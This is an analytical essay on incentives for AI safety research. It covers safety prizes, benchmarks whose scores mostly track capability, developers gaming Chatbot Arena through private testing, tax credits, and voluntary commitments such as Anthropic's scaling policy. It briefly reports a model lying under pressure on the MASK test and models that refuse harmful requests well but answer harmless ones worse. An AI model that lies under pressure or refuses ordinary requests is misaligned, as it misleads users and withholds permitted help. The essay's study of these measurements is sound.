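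The extra €60 million may still be well spent, because three attempts are more likely to succeed than one when nobody knows which approach will work. Entrants may also accept worse odds if winning brings them customers or fame. In the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for $10 million. But Rehse and Valet propose the programme because they think the market rewards safety too little, so the EU probably couldn't count on entrants collectively spending far more than the prize. The richest developers might also ignore a sum of this size.

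Developers could still agree among themselves to give high answers. Rehse and Valet acknowledge this but reply that careful design could limit it, and that imprecise information about the necessary reward is better than none. The second point is fair unless the errors all run in one direction, as they would under collusion. Cvitanić and colleagues rule out some dishonest patterns of answers by assuming that respondents cannot communicate. That assumption would be hard to defend here because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body. The EU would need its own estimate of what the work costs.

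### When a safety score measures capability

A larger problem is what the EU would be paying for. Rehse and Valet cite *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that safety is difficult to measure. Ren and colleagues combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on various safety tests, where 100 percent means an identical order and zero means no relationship.

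The correlation was 81 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 82 percent for a test of whether it recognises everyday moral considerations. The capability tests correlated with one another at an average of 67.5 percent. A developer could therefore raise its score on either safety test by training a bigger model, which it was going to do anyway. Rehse and Valet's example of a milestone, factual correctness, is close to what TruthfulQA measures. Users would still benefit from a more accurate model, but the EU might pay €90 million for one that would have arrived just as soon without the payment.

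Some safety tests measured something other than general capability. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, and the correlation between capability and safety on that test was −67 percent. A payment for reducing such flattery would have bought an improvement that developers were not already getting by building bigger models.

Later studies support the warning but narrow it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models differently. Tests of ethics and bias, among others, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of their own kind. In one widely used bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives no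 way to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test tracked reasoning more closely than bias, and that developers often report no other bias test when they release a model.

By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), a study of how readily AI agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of general ability. Tests of what a model chooses to do may be a better basis for payment than tests of what it knows. Ren and colleagues suspected this but advised checking each test, since such intuitions had often been wrong.

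Even a test that is independent of capability can reward the wrong thing. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. Just over half of the records are unsafe. The official score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, so it gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. If safe and unsafe records had equal weight, the program would score 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

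The choice of test could also decide who wins. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on a test of carrying out harmful tasks but was the worst at recognising harmless records. The harmful-task test gives a higher safety score the less of each task a model completes, so a model can do well by being incompetent. Rehse and Valet's performance requirement would help to stop such a model from winning. Desai and colleagues give another reason for such a requirement. They found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

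In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores only because filters run by their developers blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Such filters protect customers, and a programme open to any technique might reasonably pay for them. But if the EU also required developers to release their models openly, anyone could run the winning model without its filter.

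Rehse and Valet respond to worries about measurement by arguing that imperfect measures have been good enough to guide billions of dollars of investment in capability. In *Safe Generative AI*, ZEW's news release about the proposal, Walter argues that "pragmatism should have priority over perfection". However, a misleading safety score might go unnoticed until someone is harmed, whereas investors soon discover that a capability score is misleading because customers try the product and leave. Before attaching money to a test, the expert board could at least run it on existing models and discard it if it mostly tracks capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety tests, also recommends mapping what a test can and cannot measure.

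### How developers gamed a public ranking

Rehse and Valet suggested measuring the performance half of each milestone with public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They called it "pretty robust" and thought it difficult to game. Within five months, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed two million of these contests, described several ways to game it.

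The simplest way to raise a score was to enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates the score even if every version is equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Large developers also collected more of the questions that visitors to the site asked. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues more than doubled a model's success rate on a related test by training it on data from the site.

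Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the site's operators rejected the researchers' conclusions. The Decoder reports that the operators defended private testing as a way to find the version people like best. In a published response, Arena (the site's current name) disputed that private testing could raise a rating by 100 points or more, and said that open models made up 40.9 percent of the ranking, not 8.8 percent. The second dispute is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9 percent of the data and that models with only their weights published received another 29.7 percent, a total close to Arena's figure.

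In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They added the publicly released version to the site separately. Under a policy dated September 2025, LMArena lists only generally available models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from a simulation that outsiders could also change the ranking with about a thousand votes if the site had no defences, and the researchers worked with the operators to add some.

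These problems undermine Rehse and Valet's claim that public comparison is hard to game, though the method can still be useful. A cash reward would give developers a stronger motive to game it than the publicity they were competing for when Rehse and Valet wrote. The EU could limit each developer's attempts, test the version that the public will use, and repeat the test with new questions before paying. It would also need a fixed standard, because a ranking shows only how a model compares with its rivals and can change whenever they improve.

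### Paying only the first to finish

A reward for being first may encourage the haste that safety policy is meant to prevent. If skipping a month of checks raised a developer's chance of winning €90 million from one in three to one in two, it would be worth €15 million in expected winnings. Adversarial testing would catch some of the resulting flaws, but only in the type of safety that the milestone covers, so a developer racing to improve factual accuracy could still win while neglecting the security of its model's weights.

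Rehse and Valet do not discuss this risk, but changing their design could reduce it. The ZEW news release describes paying "the developers whose models reach a milestone", without limiting the reward to the first. If three developers were each confident of succeeding for €30 million, the EU could promise €30 million to every one that did. The total would still be at most €90 million, and nobody would gain by finishing a week before a rival. But the EU would then have to cap the number of winners or accept an uncertain bill, and some developers might wait to copy whoever succeeded first. The EU could also hold back part of each payment until the model had withstood several months of new attacks.

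### The AI Cyber Challenge

Rehse and Valet cite the Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as a precedent for prizes in computing. DARPA has since paid out a prize that is closer to AI safety. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that use AI to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real programs, so it could score the systems against known flaws. Teams earned more points for a working repair than for finding a flaw, and lost credit for slow or inaccurate submissions.

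The prizes totalled $29.5 million. DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part and paid each of the seven semi-final winners $2 million in August 2024. In the final, in August 2025, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. DARPA had therefore committed $21 million, about 70 percent of the money, before the final, which eased the financing problem that pull funding usually causes.

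By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and supplied repairs for 11. The unplanted flaws are the more encouraging result, because they suggest that the teams had not merely learned to recognise planted ones. Penalising inaccurate submissions, as the contest did, is also a way to reward speed without rewarding carelessness.

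Software flaws are unusually well suited to a prize, however, because a team can prove that one exists by making the program fail, then show that its repair prevents the failure. No similar test can prove that a model will not deceive its users. The challenge paid for AI that makes other software safer, so it is weaker evidence that a prize could make AI models themselves safe.

### Prizes and purchase commitments proposed in 2026

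In 2026 the prospect of large donations following Anthropic's stock-market listing led to new proposals for pull funding. Supporters argued that the few dozen people who award AI safety grants could not assess enough projects to spend the money well, whereas a prize would be open to people those grantmakers had never heard of. One proposal was for a prize of at least $100 million, modelled on the X Prizes for spaceflight and carbon removal. It called for a difficult and easily understood target but did not name one, and choosing the target is the hardest part. It also included bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for narrower results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim. These results are much easier to specify, so funders could start with the bounties while they look for a suitable target for the larger prize.

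The proposal also included an advance market commitment for tools that outside auditors need, software that reveals how a model works internally, and secure computing facilities. Donors would top up the price of AI developers' first purchases, much as they did for pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison holds in one respect, because a supplier of such tools would have only a few possible buyers and so would face the same hold-up problem as a vaccine manufacturer. A promised top-up would make its investment less risky.

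Vaccine buyers and AI developers have different interests, though. Countries that paid 20 cents a dose wanted a vaccine that worked, so their willingness to pay was a useful check on quality. A developer choosing a tool for its own audit may prefer one that finds little wrong. Donors could avoid this by subsidising tools for independent auditors or regulators instead.

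## Tax credits and government purchasing as rewards for safety work

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends on an approved activity from its tax bill. Because the credit depends on spending, the government doesn't have to specify the result in advance, which a prize would require. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a credit for safety research in March 2025. Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, have proposed another and would also reward customers who buy safer systems.

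### A 25 percent credit for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for "AI security research and responsible development". To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and keep a public safety framework up to date. The memo lists eight research areas: governance, security against attack and theft, robustness and fail-safes, fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme with advice from other agencies, and it would end after ten years.

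Under the memo's wording, the 25 percent credit could cover either the increase in a developer's spending on safety research or, once that spending exceeds the previous year's, all of it. A developer that raised its spending from $100 million to $140 million would get $10 million under the first reading and $35 million under the second. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explanation that the group published, says the aim is to pay for new research and not existing work, which favours the first reading. However, his worked example applies the 25 percent to all $40 million that an imaginary developer spends, without mentioning the previous year. He also calls the resulting $10 million "tax-exempt", but exempting $10 million of income would save the developer only $2.1 million at the US corporate rate of 21 percent, whereas a $10 million credit would save it the full amount.

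A credit on all spending would be generous but poorly targeted. A developer that raised its spending from $100 million to $101 million would receive $25.25 million for $1 million of additional research, while one that stayed at $100 million would get nothing.

### How a moving baseline shrinks the reward

Paying only for the increase has a different flaw, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. An extra dollar of research earns 25 cents now but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the lasting subsidy is

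25 − 25/1.1 ≈ 2.3 cents.

A developer that plans to cut its spending next year has no future credit to lose, so it keeps the whole 25 cents. The credit therefore favours uneven budgets. A developer that alternated between spending $100 million and $140 million a year would collect $10 million every second year, while one that spent a steady $120 million would collect nothing for the same amount of research.

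Developers that make a loss could do even worse. If they owe no tax this year and must carry the credit over to the next, they gain 25 cents and lose 25 cents at the same time, and the two cancel out. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such developers in cash or let them transfer the credit to another company.

The baseline can be set in other ways. The following table shows what a developer would receive if it had spent $100 million a year for several years and then permanently raised its spending to $140 million.

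| Baseline for the 25 percent credit | Credit in first year | Credit in second year | Lasting subsidy on an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's spending | $10 million | None | 2.3 cents |
| Average of previous three years | $10 million | $6.7 million | 4.3 cents |
| Fixed at $100 million | $10 million | $10 million | 25 cents |

The size of the subsidy also affects whether developers would accept the memo's other conditions, because few would publish a commercially useful method in return for a subsidy of 2.3 cents on the dollar.

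### What the 1981 research credit achieved

When Congress created a general credit for business research in 1981, it used the three-year average and also set the rate at 25 percent. According to the *Review of Studies of the Effectiveness of the Research Tax Credit* (1996) by GAO, Congress's auditor, the credit was actually worth 3 to 5 cents per extra dollar of research between 1981 and 1985. The 4.3 cents in the table falls within that range. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Research and Experimentation Credit* (Altshuler 1988) used tax returns and found that the average effective rate in 1981 was less than a tenth of the official rate.

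The law also set the baseline at no less than half of the current year's spending, which hurt fast-growing companies. A company whose research budget had more than doubled earned only 12.5 cents in credits on an extra dollar, but that dollar could reduce its credits over the next three years by about 21 cents, leaving it with less credit overall than if it hadn't spent the dollar. The 2025 memo has no such minimum, but its one-year baseline would give most companies a smaller subsidy than the 1981 law did.

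GAO estimated that the credit produced between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of additional research from 1981 to 1985 and cost $7 billion in tax revenue. The government paid for every increase above the baseline, including those companies would have made anyway. GAO's estimate also relied on studies that found research rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 percent when its price fell by 1 percent.

Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, found a much stronger response. She estimated that a 1 percent fall in the price of research led publicly traded manufacturers to spend about 1 percent more on it in the short run. On that estimate, the credit produced more research than it cost in revenue, even though its effective rate was only around 4 percent. Companies took several years to adjust fully, however. GAO later reviewed eight studies and found that half supported the claim that a dollar of credit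 produced at least a dollar of research. It did not consider this adequate evidence, partly because the studies relied on public company accounts, as Hall's did, which are a poor guide to the credit a company could claim.

If safety research responds to price as other industrial research did, a 2.3 percent subsidy would add roughly $0.5 million to $2.3 million to a $100 million budget. A credit with a fixed baseline would add $5 million to $25 million. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the disagreement between GAO and Hall.

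In 1989, Congress replaced the three-year average with a baseline that didn't rise when a company did extra research. The new baseline was the share of sales that the company had spent on research from 1984 to 1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. For AI safety, Congress could set the baseline as a share of a developer's total research spending. If the share were 5 percent, a developer with a $2 billion research budget would earn the credit on safety spending above $100 million. The baseline would rise if the developer expanded its work on capabilities, so it could not earn the credit simply by letting safety spending grow along with the rest of its research.

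### Rewards for buyers, purchasing priority and public honours

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a tax credit for safety research and incentives for people who buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Their 2025 draft was harsher, and its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), calls for escalating tax penalties on developers that do not comply.

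Under the buyers' credit described in Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), a business that chose a certified model might get back 10 percent of what it paid per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. Certification would cover areas such as resistance to attack and to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Foreign developers would also have a reason to seek certification, since American customers could claim the credit on any certified product. Arbel compares this with US tax advantages for energy-efficient goods, which he says led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products. However, there is no test for deception comparable to measuring a refrigerator's electricity use in a laboratory. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

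The buyers' credit pays for a result, so, unlike the research credit, it could reward early work. If a developer sold $2 billion of services a year to eligible customers, the credit would be worth $200 million a year to the developer and its customers together. Getting the certificate a month earlier would be worth about $17 million. But most of those sales would have happened anyway, and if the certificate were easy to get, the government would only be subsidising the use of AI.

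Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for developers that lead on safety. They would get priority consideration for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, as a precedent. Under Warp Speed, however, the government contracted to buy vaccine doses in advance. Priority consideration does not oblige an agency to buy anything, so a developer could not finance years of research with it the way a vaccine manufacturer might with a guaranteed order.

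Giving developers priority in government purchasing needs no new tax break, and an agency that uses a model has its own reasons to care whether the model fails. But agencies also want capable models, and a military buyer may want fewer restrictions on how it uses them. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. The government could use the same influence to weaken safeguards. Offering simpler compliance as a reward is also risky, because a developer that qualified with one good model might face less scrutiny of the next.

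Arbel's cheapest proposal is a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. Winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He points to the Baldrige Award for quality in American organisations. An analysis estimated that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which commissioned the analysis, also runs the award and had an interest in a favourable result. Arbel also notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. The programme selects workplaces with good safety records, so recognition cannot explain the whole difference. He would add a public safety leaderboard and argues that prestige is hard to fake, but developers have used private testing to improve their Chatbot Arena scores, which is a reason to doubt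 this.

### No safety credit in Congress

Neither proposal appears to have become a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Republicans to include its credit in the 2025 budget package. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) described an incentive as probably easier for lawmakers to accept than regulation. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025) reported that no tax incentive tied to security audits of AI had advanced beyond a proposal.

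Lawmakers have since introduced other AI tax measures. FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* describes a 30 percent credit for training workers to use AI, capped at $2,500 per employee a year. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reviews bills and drafts from the summer of 2026 that would tax data centres or tokens, or end existing tax breaks. None of these would reward safety research. A token tax could work against Arbel's buyers' credit by raising the price of certified and uncertified models alike.

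In April 2026 Arbel argued that rewards were more realistic than mandates because Washington had little interest in regulation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that by September members of Congress had proposed compulsory audits and shutdown mechanisms, but it listed no bill for a safety tax credit. Congress had not passed those mandates, so Arbel may still be right that a credit would be easier to enact.

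### Whether rich developers would respond

Arbel says the credit is meant to change how frontier developers spend additional money, so it could work even if they already have plenty for safety research and choose to spend it on other things. A director deciding how to use a new team of engineers or cluster of chips would find safety work cheaper than before. He adds that OpenAI had ample capital when it promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team that, by his account, got only 1 to 2 percent.

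In principle, a subsidy can change a rich company's decision, because even a rich company can turn down a project that costs more than it brings in. Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and is worth $90 million to the developer. An effective subsidy of 25 percent lowers the cost to $75 million, which makes the project worthwhile. With the 2.3 percent subsidy that a moving baseline provides, the project still costs $97.7 million, and the developer turns it down. Hall's results also suggest that established companies respond to the price of research.

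But the price of computing time may understate what the developer gives up. If $10 million of computing time would earn $20 million when used to train a better product, a $2.5 million credit is unlikely to persuade the developer to use it for safety research instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that, according to one developer's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers, so there may be a lot of research computing to redirect. The paper also finds, however, that additional computing power for safety achieves relatively little when much safety progress happens without it. In that case, slowing capability research helps more because it gives safety work time to catch up, but a tax credit for safety does not require a developer to slow down.

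A credit also leaves the developer with more money to spend on anything. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which extra resources can improve safety, especially when there are few competitors, because developers can afford to work on safety and capabilities together. This gives some support to subsidising rich companies, though the case is weaker when they have many rivals.

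Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. He argues that the credit redirected the attention of companies that were already well financed. Hundreds of these treatments were approved in the following decades, but that count does not show how many the credit caused, because the Act also gave each approved drug seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease. A company might have developed a drug for the monopoly alone. An AI safety credit would offer no such monopoly, and the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to share their findings.

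The Act also shows how companies can exploit a definition. It generally treats a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the US, which gives companies a reason to define a patient group narrowly or apply early. In March 2020 Gilead obtained orphan status for remdesivir as a treatment for COVID-19, when the US still had fewer than 200,000 confirmed cases. Days later, after public criticism, it asked regulators to withdraw the status. Deciding whether a project counts as AI safety research requires more judgement than counting patients.

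### Relabelling capability research as safety

Some research makes a model both safer and more profitable. For example, training it to follow instructions reliably can prevent accidents and attract customers. "Human-AI collaboration", one of the eight areas in the 2025 memo, could include ordinary product design. A developer that moved $40 million of existing work from its capability budget to its safety budget would collect $10 million without doing any new research.

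Arbel thinks the most serious objection to research subsidies is that developers could claim them for capabilities work by relabelling it as safety work. He replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to redirect a modest subsidy. But relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme. If a project serves both purposes, an accountant can choose the one that earns a credit, and few outsiders would notice.

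A fixed baseline would make relabelling more profitable. Relabelling $40 million of work would earn a developer $10 million every year, whereas with a moving baseline it earns $10 million once, and the developer must relabel more the next year to collect again. Congress would therefore need stronger checks against relabelling if it used a fixed baseline to increase the credit's effect on spending.

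Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose checking claims through attestation, in which someone formally vouches for a claim, and audit. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed their 2025 draft, they would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify, such as alignment research and testing against attacks, and refine them later. Narotzki also reports that they concede tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI projects. The general research credit had similar trouble. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that, 25 years after Congress created the credit, critics still complained that its definition of qualified research was inadequate and unsettled.

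One solution would be for independent AI specialists to decide whether a project qualified before it began, and for the IRS to then check payroll and computing records to confirm that the developer had spent the money on it. Publishing the research would let other researchers challenge doubtful claims, except where the developer had removed the relevant details for security. Even a perfect audit would establish only that the research took place. Paying for better scores on safety tests instead would bring back the problem that many of those scores rise with general capability.

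### Why a constant credit does little to bring work forward

A research credit pays for effort whenever it occurs. Suppose a developer could start a $40 million safety project now or a year from now, and the full cost qualified for a constant 25 percent credit. The project would cost $30 million after the credit. At a 10 percent discount rate, waiting a year would reduce that to about $27.3 million in today's money. The developer would save about $2.7 million by waiting, compared with $3.6 million without the credit, so most of the reason to delay would remain.

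To remove the incentive to wait, the rate would have to fall to 17.5 percent in the second year, about 9 percent in the third and almost nothing in the fourth. The 2025 memo instead proposes 25 percent for ten years and then nothing, which would encourage developers to hurry mainly near the end, and only if they believed the credit would expire. They might reasonably expect an extension and wait, because Congress extended the general research credit 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, according to the U.S. Treasury.

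## Voluntary deadlines from the Seoul summit to Anthropic's roadmap

Unlike a constant tax credit, a deadline might bring safety work forward, even if it is voluntary and the developer can't be fined for missing it. The broadest test of this began in May 2024, when the 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

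### Who met the Paris deadline

The signatories agreed to be open about how they applied their frameworks, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The two host governments appointed no one to judge the frameworks, and a company that published nothing faced no penalty.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they went to Seoul, so they had little left to do to meet the deadline. Several other companies waited until the deadline. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford reported from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had launched frameworks around the time of the summit there.

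| Company | Framework at the time of the Paris summit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In force since September 2023, rewritten in October 2024 | Early |
| Google DeepMind | Published in 2024, updated around the summit | Early |
| OpenAI | Published before Seoul, with a progress report around the summit | Early |
| Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft | Launched around the summit | On time |
| xAI | Draft made up largely of placeholders | Fuller version six months late |

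Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft had nine months to publish, and all four did so close to the deadline. This suggests that the deadline affected when they published, though some might have done so anyway.

It is harder to establish which companies never published a framework. The other signatories were Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Wildeford was giving examples, so a company missing from his list may still have met the deadline. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so at least four of the original 16 did neither that year, though some of those may have published one earlier.

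A company could also meet the deadline with a poor document. xAI had a document to show in Paris, but its fuller framework did not appear until August 2025, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. That framework included an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

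### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

Many of the same companies had already made promises to the White House in 2023, with no deadlines because the White House announced that the companies would act on them immediately. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how far 16 signatories could show that they had kept these promises by the end of 2024.

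The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment to research on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point only if documents it had published showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

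The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to produce evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, scoring 17 percent on average. Its three indicators covered cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

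The scores are better evidence of how little the public could verify than of how often companies broke their commitments. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good security reasons for saying little about its defences. Some signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect.

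The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing the actions they took to meet it. Outsiders would then know when to expect a report, even if the commitment itself has no deadline.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

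In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI promised to give a new team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Unlike the White House commitments, the promise included a quantity, but OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured or arrange for anyone outside the company to measure what the team received.

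The phrase "secured by then" also matters a great deal for a company that is growing quickly. If a developer had secured 100 units of computing power when it made the promise and later expanded to 1,000, it would owe the safety team 20 units, only 2 percent of the new total. Arbel's figure of 1 to 2 percent could therefore be a small fraction of what OpenAI promised or close to all of it, depending on which total he means.

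Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave more direct evidence of a shortfall. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, with more than three years left in the promised period. OpenAI had set no yearly amounts, so it could have answered any earlier complaint by saying that the rest of the computing power was still to come.

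### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tied its main promise to what its models could do. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. It placed its existing models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. The policy required stronger security before Anthropic trained such a model and stronger safeguards against misuse before it released one. If its models advanced faster than its protections, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

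In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that this was perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to the 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

The policy did prompt some safety work. In a post about version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, even though it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist, and a developer with no such policy would have had less reason to build them so soon.

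Anthropic also relaxed several requirements as they became due or inconvenient. It had promised to evaluate its models every three months, and in October 2024 it reported finishing its latest round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a history of the changes, so few employees could steal a model that they did not significantly affect the risk.

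Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the company's general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds were hard to apply. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, it found governments slow to act and more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, the highest levels might require protection against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible".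 Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and can't make that argument. Anthropic can still pause in other situations, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

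The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He objected that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

### The dates in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets target dates for improving its protections. Anthropic calls these targets public goals, not "hard commitments". The table combines the roadmap on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) with its archive of former goals (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic itself decided the status of every goal.

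| Goal | Target date | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on improving safeguards by changing how long it keeps customer data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Plan a small research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026, then 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
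| Build a prototype that traces a model's output to a specific set of weights | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check models and training data against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Find weaknesses in classifiers better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
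| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with goals added in October |

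Anthropic reported that it had achieved five of the six goals whose dates had passed, and a later goal almost three months early. It may have finished two of the five slightly late, because it reported one complete by a day after its target date and the other by a week after.

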